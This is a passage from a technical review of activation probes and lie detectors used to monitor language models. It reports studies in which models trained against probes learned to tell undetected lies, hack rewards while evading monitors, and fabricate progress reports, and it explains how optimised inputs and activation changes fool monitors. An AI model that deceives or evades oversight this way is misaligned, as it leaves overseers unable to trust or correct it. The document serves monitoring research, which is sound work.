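where θ stands for the model's weights and h(y) is the activation on the text y. This tells training how to adjust every weight so that the same text gets a lower score. Nothing in the expression requires the text to improve.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to write texts that earn high rewards. With a task reward r(y) and a penalty on the probe's score, the update follows

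E[ (r(y) − λs(y)) ∂ log π(y)/∂θ ]

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. Here the score is just a number attached to a text. The full derivative of the average score would also include a term for how the score of a fixed text changes with the weights, and this update leaves that term out.

A reward on sampled text can select for changes in a model's representations without specifying them. The activation that the probe reads at one token also helps determine the tokens that follow. Making low-scoring texts more likely can therefore strengthen the internal states that lead to them, and these states may also lower the probe's score on other texts.

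A developer can remove this incentive by computing the score on a frozen copy of the original model. Training can then improve the score only by changing the model's wording.

### Lie detectors that help to label data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this safer arrangement. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI about rumours of a problem, and in the deceptive answer the AI denies an incident described in the background facts. They trained a linear probe on the original model's activations for 5% of the data, then ran it on the rest to help with labelling.

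The labellers were simulated. Cheap ones prefer a lie that they don't notice, and an expensive one reviews whatever the probe flags. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that the label favours the truthful answer is

P = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

so an undetected lie wins about 73% of comparisons and a detected one about 12%. This leaves the model with a reason to lie whenever the probe won't notice.

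The result depended heavily on the probe's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the model's answers to each prompt, lied in more than 85% of their answers when the probe caught less than roughly 70–75% of lies. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

A short calculation shows that the deceptive models had adapted to the probe. If the probe catches a share p of all lies, a typical lie is worth

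2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so honesty should earn more than lying whenever the probe catches more than one third of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, a typical lie has an expected reward of only 0.29. But the model trained with that probe learned to tell lies that the probe misses. It lied 93% of the time, and nearly all its answers scored below the alarm threshold.

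Many of those lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms, so the probe was still of some use.

The training algorithm also made a difference. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model never gets feedback on lies it generates itself. At realistic detection rates, DPO kept deception below 25%.

Limiting how far the model could move from its starting point also helped. The usual limit is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty gave around 90% undetected deception, and a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty keeps the model's behavior close to the reference model's,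 so how well it prevents deception depends on how honest the reference model is.

The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The reward models' preference for undetected lies didn't weaken with size, but the larger reference models were more honest to begin with. A reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference did.

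The improvement with scale is encouraging, but 14% is still one answer in seven, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size. False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe that had learned from other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high detection rates when the training data came from the model itself.

Both studies score the original model's activations, so they mainly test whether the text changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also refit the probe to the trained models' activations, and the rates of undetected deception stayed about the same.

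### Probe scores as rewards

Wong and colleagues included the probe's score in the reward, computing it from the activations of the model in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. Exploiting the loophole is reward hacking, and they could detect it without the probe. They repeated every experiment ten times with the data in different orders.

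In every set of runs with a probe penalty, the model first evaded the probe by changing the text it wrote. The representation moved only after reward hacking had become common, by an average of −0.24 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. Checking only the final model would have revealed both changes but not their order. The order suggests that the initial weakness was in the probe, which already missed some kinds of hacking, and that continued training made that weakness worse.

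This disagrees with some earlier work. Wong and colleagues contrast their finding with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and *Honesty Is a Race* cites a study in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through it. The strength of the penalty may partly explain the difference. In Wong's runs, penalties that made up more of the total reward tended to produce more drift, though the correlation was weak (0.24). According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a large enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe could prevent evasion.

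Weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because weak penalties didn't stop the hacking. Strong penalties stopped it more often, but when the penalty was proportional to the score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that had a low score but gave almost only wrong answers.

Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, eliminated drift in the representation. A dropped answer contributes nothing to the update, so training doesn't push the model away from whatever set off the probe. Training still rewards hacks that the probe misses, though, and some models learned those hacks.

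The researchers also tried a probe fitted to examples from three earlier runs without a monitor. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, they saw neither hacking nor drift. In seven new runs that differed only in the random seed, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by −0.32. The representation can therefore move even when the penalty appears to have worked. If a developer kept the probe as an alarm after such a run, it would be less sensitive than before, and the model's behaviour would not reveal this.

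A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of these results. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real ones with similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern to exploit. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real probe's errors cluster on certain kinds of answer, so a model can earn much more than the average hack does by producing answers of those kinds.

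Some penalties on activations seem to work. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations while the model writes code. After long training with the stronger of two penalties, 0.0% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating, compared with 50.9% for another probe fitted to the same labels. At half that strength, the detector did worse than the other probe.

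The same work trained a model against a text-only detector. The model learned to evade it, and cheating rose again, to 46% of passing solutions. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This is a good argument for keeping one monitor out of training, but such a monitor can still fail. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that fine-tuned models also misled probes that were absent from their training.

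Training can also reward good probe readings. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes for factual accuracy to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct doubtful claims. When run together with the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, so this figure doesn't show the effect of training alone.

### Gradients through the probe

Differentiating through the activations should make it easiest for the representation to move while the behaviour stays. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows this happening, and also a way to reduce it. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral 7B that never had any moderation. The training loss for each token was

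max(0, 1 + z(h))

where z(h) is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. The loss reaches zero once the score is −1 or less. A KL term discouraged other changes.

With a fixed probe, the activations crossed the probe's boundary and the loss went to zero, but the answers remained harmful, with average scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness.

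The researchers then refit the probe after every step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled texts. This time harmfulness fell substantially, probably because moving the activations lowered the loss only briefly. Once harmful texts cross the probe's boundary, the next update redraws it between harmful and harmless texts, so the lasting way to lower the loss is to write something harmless.

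The method also worked for honesty. On a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The answers stayed coherent. New probes separated honest from dishonest examples almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 originally.

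The harmfulness result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a very tasty dish can be "a bomb". A large share of the other answers were broken text. A probe can only penalise bad answers, not specify what a good one would be.

The tests of monitorability are also limited, because their held-out examples came from the same dataset as the examples used to fit the probes. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between that dataset's honest and dishonest texts, but not that a new probe would catch a lie the model had learned to tell during training.

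*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, compared using a probe's gradient directly with training on probe-labelled data. It trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on toxic comments, with and without a penalty whose gradient passed through a fixed probe. The penalty had little effect on behaviour, reducing the share of toxic answers from 38% to 35%. It lowered the probe's AUC from 0.974 to 0.942, but refitting the probe brought the AUC back to 0.973.

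In the next experiment, the probe was used only to choose the better answer in each pair for DPO. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, and a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.926. When a text-only classifier chose the answers instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but the AUC of a refitted probe dropped to 0.770. If this result replicates, keeping the probe out of training can be worse for monitoring than using it to choose answers. But each result comes from a single noisy run, so it's better to treat the comparison as a reason to repeat the experiment.

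Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His worry fits the fixed probes well and the updated probes less well, though nobody has yet tested the updated probes under much stronger training pressure.

### Drift without a penalty

A probe can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. The score of a fixed text changes by

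w · (h₁(y) − h₀(y))

whenever training changes the activation along w, whatever the purpose of the training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this matters. He trained linear probes for four properties, such as harmfulness and the presence of personal data, on two open models. He then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again, 2,520 times in all.

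Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely caused a large drop in probe accuracy (at least 0.05 in AUC) in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70. Probes for personal data degraded most and probes for refusal least.

The information had mostly survived. Probes refitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in the cases that Duan checked. Labels turned out to be unnecessary. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and looked for a matrix A that maps the new activations back onto the old ones:

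A h₁(x) ≈ h₀(x)

The old probe then scores A h₁ instead of h₁, which is equivalent to using the corrected direction Aᵀw. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan tested only routine updates. Training against a probe might change representations mainly on the examples the probe should flag, and a map fitted to ordinary text could miss that change.

Longer training can damage probes more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation of the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, and a full repair also required stretching some directions. The paper also describes a failure that realigning the activations can't fix. Pushing a model's internal state towards a reconstruction of that state removed the content the reconstruction missed, so even new probes couldn't find it.

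A fall in a probe's accuracy after training isn't evidence of evasion on its own. The model has to be compared with one that had the same training but no penalty. Wehner and Fritz had such a comparison for their direct penalty. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the runs that dropped flagged answers provide a partial comparison. They involved similar training and showed no drift, so the penalty probably caused the drift in the other runs.

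### J-lens readings before and after training

None of these studies trained against the J-lens, but ordinary training changes its readings too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version on a message from a user who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. As the models read the message, the post-trained model's J-lens readings included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's included words like "pain" and "feels". The two models then gave similar answers, so in this case training changed when the concern appeared in the readings more than whether the model expressed it.

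A more direct test for monitoring used a model that earlier researchers had deliberately made misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. After they gave it safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

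Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of the J-lens list as the answer began. They found almost none of these words in a comparison model trained without the documents or the coding training. The count was already substantial after training on the documents alone, rose with the coding training, and fell partway after the safety training.

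The weaker deception signal after safety training may be partly accurate, because the training did improve the model's behaviour in some settings. The readings also came from ordinary coding requests, while the lasting misbehaviour was on agentic tasks, where the signal may have been as strong as before. The result therefore shows that a weaker signal doesn't mean the problem has gone away, but it doesn't establish that safety training hid the deception from the lens. Measuring the signal and the behaviour on the same agentic runs would test that.

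The words appeared after the model had learned about cheating from the documents but before it had been rewarded for cheating. The lens may therefore have been picking up what the model had recently read as well as what it was inclined to do.

The other experiment deliberately changed the readings, using a method called counterfactual reflection training. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work partway through each of 10,000 tasks, then interrupted it with a question such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for it. The training covered only the reflections, so it never showed the model how to behave in the task itself.

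They then tested the model without any interruption. In one test, the model must write a progress report after an agent has failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. A grader scored the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were also more prominent in J-lens readings taken before the model wrote anything.

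To check whether these words mattered, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's dishonesty score rose back to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so it doesn't make every model more dishonest. Nearly all the improvement seems to have depended on the concepts that training added to the monitored component.

A second test, in which the model plays a professional with hidden instructions to mislead, gave a less clear result. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 word vectors raised it to 0.23. But the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of its effect did not depend on training. Some of the improvement from training also remained after the removal.

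In this case the reading and the behaviour changed together, as a developer would hope. The result also means that training on text about how a model would answer a question can change the lens readings even when nobody asks that question. After such training, the appearance of "honest" in the readings is partly a product of the training data, so developers have to measure again how well it indicates honest behaviour.

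## How far a reading withstands worst-case perturbations

Training changes readings by changing the model's weights. Even with the weights fixed, a reading can fail if someone uses an optimiser to find an input, or a direct change to the activations, that alters the reading.

A probe's average accuracy is a poor guide to its worst-case performance, because the average weights inputs by how often they occur, while an optimiser needs only one input that evades the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, but it missed 42.46% of a set of harmful requests that another model had disguised. The weighted error is low partly because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when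 prompted to classify the same requests, missed 33.87%, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Nobody had tuned the requests against the probe, so the 42.46% miss rate doesn't measure its worst case.

Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets the alarm threshold at the r-th highest score among m harmless calibration runs. If the next harmless run is an independent draw from the same distribution, its chance of setting off the alarm is at most r/(m + 1), or 1% for the tenth highest of 999 scores. This bound covers false alarms but not misses, and it doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an optimiser, because they are not independent draws.

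### The margin of a linear probe

A worst-case guarantee names a set of changes and promises that none of them flips the reading. For a linear probe, we can work out that set exactly. Adding δ to the activation h changes the score s(h) = w·h + b by w·δ, so bringing the score to zero requires

w·δ = −s(h)

The size of w·δ is never greater than ||w|| ||δ||, where the double bars stand for a vector's length. Any change that reaches the boundary must therefore satisfy

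||δ|| ≥ |s(h)| / ||w||

The change δ = −s(h) w / ||w||² has exactly this length, so the bound is the true distance, called the margin. If the alarm threshold τ is not zero, s(h) − τ replaces s(h).

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The length of w is 5, so the margin is 10 / 5 = 2. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

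Random changes move the score much less than worst-case changes of the same length. In d dimensions, a random change of length ε typically moves the score by about ε||w||/√d. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random change would therefore have to be about 64 times as long as the worst-case change to have the same effect. A probe can pass a test with heavy random noise even though a small, deliberately chosen change would flip its output.

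An attacker usually controls the model's input, not its activations. Suppose the layers below the probe stretch any change to the input x by at most a factor L:

||h(x′) − h(x)|| ≤ L ||x′ − x||

L is called a Lipschitz constant. If L is 8, an input change shorter than 2/8 = 0.25 moves the activation by less than 2 and can't flip the reading, so 0.25 is the certified radius. For a language model, x is the list of vectors that represent the input tokens. If the vectors for every pair of different tokens are more than 0.25 apart, this certificate doesn't cover even a one-word change to the text.

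### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the bounds for its layers. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 430,000, and a margin of 2 gives a certified radius of about 0.000005.

The product bound assumes that the change one layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most, which may never happen. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound is 64, but the two layers together stretch any change by at most 8. The bound also counts movement of the activation in every direction, although only movement along w affects the probe.

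*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) notes that residual connections necessarily make the upper bound grow in this way. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) tried to keep the bound small by limiting the weights during training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer reached 21% accuracy on internet text with a bound below 10. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. A certificate based on this bound would be worthless, even though the network almost certainly amplifies perturbations by far less.

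*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, explains that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies token vectors together, so its sensitivity grows with their size, much as the slope of x² grows with x. A bound can still hold over a limited range of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) certified local bounds for some MLP blocks of the small model TinyLlama, but its bound for a whole model depends on an assumption about the other parts. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

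Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem by leaving the lower layers out. They trained three models to detect harmful text, each ending in a linear score on the last hidden state, which has the same form as a linear probe. They then drew boxes around the hidden states of toxic texts and checked whether the detector would flag everything inside. The lowest score in a box is easy to find, because each coordinate contributes separately:

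s_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

where l_i and u_i are the box's limits in coordinate i. For the probe above, take a box from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 2 in the second. Its lowest score is 3 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −1, although the activation (2, 1) inside it scores 10.

With every arrangement of boxes, Kezins and colleagues found points in the boxes that the detectors would fail to flag, even for a Llama 3.1 8B detector with an AUC of 0.994. Some of the toxic texts they used to draw the boxes already scored far below the threshold, so a single box around all of them was bound to fail. The single box for Llama also contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful certificate would have left most of them uncovered.

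They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the toxic texts' hidden states and calculated what share of each distribution the detector would flag. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100% but reduced the detector's accuracy on BERT from 90% to 70.5%. These figures are averages over a fitted distribution, so they don't rule out an optimiser finding hidden states that the detector misses.

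### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without any bound on the layers. The standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. With two classes and p_A above one half, no input change shorter than

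R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

To see why, note that moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers with the same p_A on the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls to

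Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ||δ||/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ||δ|| is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the proof needs no knowledge of the network.

A linear probe is a classifier with a flat boundary. If we add noise with σ = 1 to the earlier activation (2, 1), p_A is Φ(2), or about 0.977, and R is 2, which equals the margin. Smoothing the activations therefore gains nothing for a linear probe. The method is useful when we add the noise to the input, before the nonlinear layers.

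More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. On the image benchmark ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images was 67% at the noise level used for the smaller radius and 44% at the level used for the larger one.

Certifying a large radius also takes many samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit to only about 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses 2,000 per image as its baseline and proposes a method that needs less computation,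 but that method guarantees only that failures are rare across all inputs and provides no guarantee for any particular one.

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so methods for text mask or replace random tokens instead. The radius is then the number of tokens someone could change without altering the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified a safety detector built on GPT-4o for an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a detector built on Llama 3 8B, the average was 6.41, but only for changes within a region at the end of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also masks tokens at random, and its model declines to answer when the vote is too close to certify. *CluCERT* (2025), which tries to reduce the computation such certificates need, describes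 earlier work on text as limited and computationally intensive.

None of these certificates is for an activation probe. The theorem would allow one, because the classifier could consist of the model's lower layers followed by the probe. But certification would need thousands of extra runs through those layers for each input, which would take far more computation than running a language-model classifier once. That would defeat the purpose of using a probe. Kramár and colleagues' probes match language-model classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

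### A stable reading can miss the behaviour

A certificate shows that a reading is stable under small changes, but a monitor's reading must also change when the behaviour changes.

Suppose the alarm on the earlier probe, with w = (3, 4), sounds at a score of 20, and the model falsifies its report whenever 4h₁ − 3h₂ is above 10. The activation (2, 1) scores 10, so its margin is again 2. There, 4h₁ − 3h₂ is 5 and the report is honest. At (6, −2) it is 30 and the report is false, but the probe's score is still 10 and the margin is still 2. The alarm misses the falsification because the activation has changed only in a direction the probe ignores.

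A monitor that always gives the same reading has an infinite certified radius, so a large radius alone doesn't show that a monitor is good. Certificates for image classifiers assume that a small change to a picture leaves the object in it the same. This assumption can fail for text, since Chen and colleagues point out that twenty added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A certificate that covered those twenty tokens would guarantee the same reading for both requests, which would be wrong for one of them.

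*ServeGuard* (2026) certifies that an add-on to a model's weights can shift a linear reading only by a bounded amount. It acknowledges that a model can pass this check and still be unsafe.

Readings can also be unstable when the behaviour stays the same. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi studied ordinary typing errors, which were not intended to fool the probe and leave the user's intent and the model's response essentially unchanged. At the token with the error, the direction that the probe reads rotated by 43° to 56°. The effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens. About three common typos per message lowered a probe's detection rate for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes) by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate.

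### States that no prompt can produce

A worst-case search over activations may find states that are unreachable, meaning no actual input produces them in an unaltered run. The margin of 2 counts every change of that length, including changes that lead to unreachable states.

Activation steering is a common intervention in which a researcher adds a fixed vector v to a model's activations at every token position, for example to make the model stop refusing requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, with probability 1, the steered activation is outside the reachable set, meaning that no prompt could produce it without the intervention.

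The proof starts from a difference in number. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. For any pair of prompts, Mishra and colleagues define

g(Θ, v) = ||natural activation − steered activation||²

where Θ stands for the model's weights. An exact match means g = 0. With smooth activation functions, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. The zeros of such a function have no volume unless the function is zero everywhere. With v = 0, g is just the distance between two prompts' natural activations, and an earlier theorem shows that this isn't always zero. Randomly drawn weights and a random v therefore give an exact match with probability zero. Adding up the zeros for all possible prompts still gives zero.

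Researchers usually compute a steering vector as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, rather than choosing it at random, and a second theorem covers vectors of this kind. A third theorem shows that if a vector is built to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token. The results carry over to trained models because a finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves the property. However, they assume exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers.

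Tests on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters agreed with the theorems. An existing algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual. Prompts that used examples to produce similar behaviour moved the model's activations further from the steered ones.

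Successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect inside the model. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points they found in their boxes back into text, so it's also unclear whether any prompt could produce those points. The swap experiments on Claude used a different intervention, but the counting argument suggests that prompts probably can't produce their altered activations exactly either.

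The theorems leave open whether a prompt can come close to a steered activation, which Mishra and colleagues plan to study. Prompts could miss almost every steered activation and still come close, just as points on a fine grid miss almost every location in a room but there is always one nearby. Closeness matters for a monitor because every activation within the margin gets the same reading. A prompt doesn't have to come close in every dimension to avoid triggering a linear probe. It only has to produce a low score, and many different activations have the same score.

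The result doesn't protect a monitor from someone who can edit activations directly, as anyone running an open-weight model can. It also doesn't limit what a model could do to its own readings, because every state in an ordinary run is reachable by definition, including any the model produces by steering those readings.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised inputs, some of them real text, can make activation monitors give a harmless reading while the model still produces harmful output, without any change to its weights. They call the resulting states "obfuscated activations". This doesn't show that a model would find such states by itself, since the optimisation used information about the monitor that a model in ordinary use doesn't receive.

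### Defences and their costs

One obvious defence is adversarial training, which means fitting the monitor to the worst changes as well as to ordinary examples. For a linear probe and activation changes of length up to ε, the worst case for a harmful example has a simple form:

s(h) − ε||w||

With the earlier numbers and ε = 1, training would use a score of 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 10. This is equivalent to requiring a wider margin, so it needs no search, but it protects only against changes of length up to ε. Protecting against larger changes requires examples of inputs that fool the probe.

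Bailey and colleagues alternated between finding inputs that fooled a harmfulness monitor and refitting the monitor on those inputs. After more than 70 rounds, they could still find new inputs that fooled it. This suggests that many regions of activation space combine harmful output with a harmless reading, because the monitor should have learned to cover them all by then if there were only a few.

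The model wrote incorrect SQL queries more often when it also had to evade the monitor. Bailey and colleagues call this an obfuscation tax in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. They add that some probe designs resist evasion better than others, but that this only partly fixes the weakness. The obfuscation tax also matters for steering, because a model that hides a demanding computation from a monitor may do the computation worse.

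Refitting a probe works only if the new examples contain the change that defeats it. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model learned to evade monitors for concepts held out from its training. When the researchers refitted the monitors on the fine-tuned model's ordinary activations, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose only from 4.0% to 14.6%, and the results varied widely between concepts. The ordinary activations had hardly changed, so the new monitors were nearly the same as the old ones. Fitting monitors on known cases of evasion raised detection to 98.6%, but the researchers point out that a developer who could already identify those cases would have little need for the monitor.

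In Duan's experiments, refitting did work after the routine updates, which had moved the activations on ordinary text. With the continuous refitting in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the improved models kept at least 95% of their general performance. Wehner and Fritz found that using several probes at once helped only slightly, so it isn't an easy substitute for refitting.

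Typing errors are easier to defend against because they don't adapt to the monitor. David and colleagues reduced the loss caused by typos from 12 points to 3.7 by adding typos to the probe's training data, which left its accuracy on clean text essentially unchanged. They reduced the loss to 0.6 points with another method, appending a short fixed text after the user's message and applying the probe to a token there, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. This method requires processing a few more tokens.

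Defences against people who do adapt have greater drawbacks, often in the form of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs, and the one that missed the fewest disguised attacks would be unusable in practice.

| Detector | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
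| Similar probe that takes the highest score from each part | 22.97% | 1.85% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe changed in the same way after training | 3.94% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 20.65% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

Passing only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

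Developers can also train the model instead of the monitor. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an optimiser disturbs its activations. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way on 572 harmful requests. The training reduced the success rate of one prompt attack from 92.8% to zero, but reduced the success rate of directly steering the model's activations only from 99.0% to 91.0%. The test measured whether the model complied, not whether a monitor would have detected the attacks.

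## What a partial monitor can guarantee

Many different activations can give a monitor the same reading. In the last section's example, the states (2, 1) and (6, −2) both scored 10, although the report was honest in the first and false in the second. A rule that uses only the score must give both states the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A reading therefore settles whether behaviour is harmful only if all reachable states with that reading agree on the harm. If r(h) is the reading and b(h) is the harm, this means that for any two reachable states h and h′,

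if r(h) = r(h′), then b(h) = b(h′)

When this holds, each reading has one correct verdict, and a monitor can be right every time even though it leaves most of the activation unread. The condition only has to hold for states that some input can produce. For example, if no input could produce a dishonest state with a score of 10, that score would prove the report honest.

A "state" here has to include everything that affects the behaviour, such as the activations stored at earlier positions. Because a model's output is partly random, b(h) is best understood as expected harm.

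Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so with exact arithmetic almost any probe weights would give every prompt its own score. The score would then identify the prompt and therefore the behaviour. But nobody has a table of all possible prompts in which to look up a score, and computers round numbers. For a monitor to be usable, states with nearly equal readings, or at least states on the same side of the alarm threshold, must lead to the same behaviour. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* clearly failed this test, because it missed most falsifying runs at its stricter threshold.

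### Bounding the harm that a reading leaves open

Even if states with the same reading disagree, a monitor can give a guarantee as long as they don't disagree by much. Write the harm as b(m, u), where m is the monitored component and u the unmonitored one. Suppose that, with m fixed, harm changes by at most L for each unit of change in u:

|b(m, u) − b(m, u′)| ≤ L ||u − u′||

Suppose also that the reachable values of u that go with this m are never more than D apart. The highest and lowest harm compatible with the reading then differ by at most LD, and an estimate halfway between them is off by at most

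LD / 2

In general, no estimate can have a worst-case error below LD/2. If two reachable states have the same reading but differ in harm by LD, any single estimate of the harm will be off by at least LD/2 for one of them.

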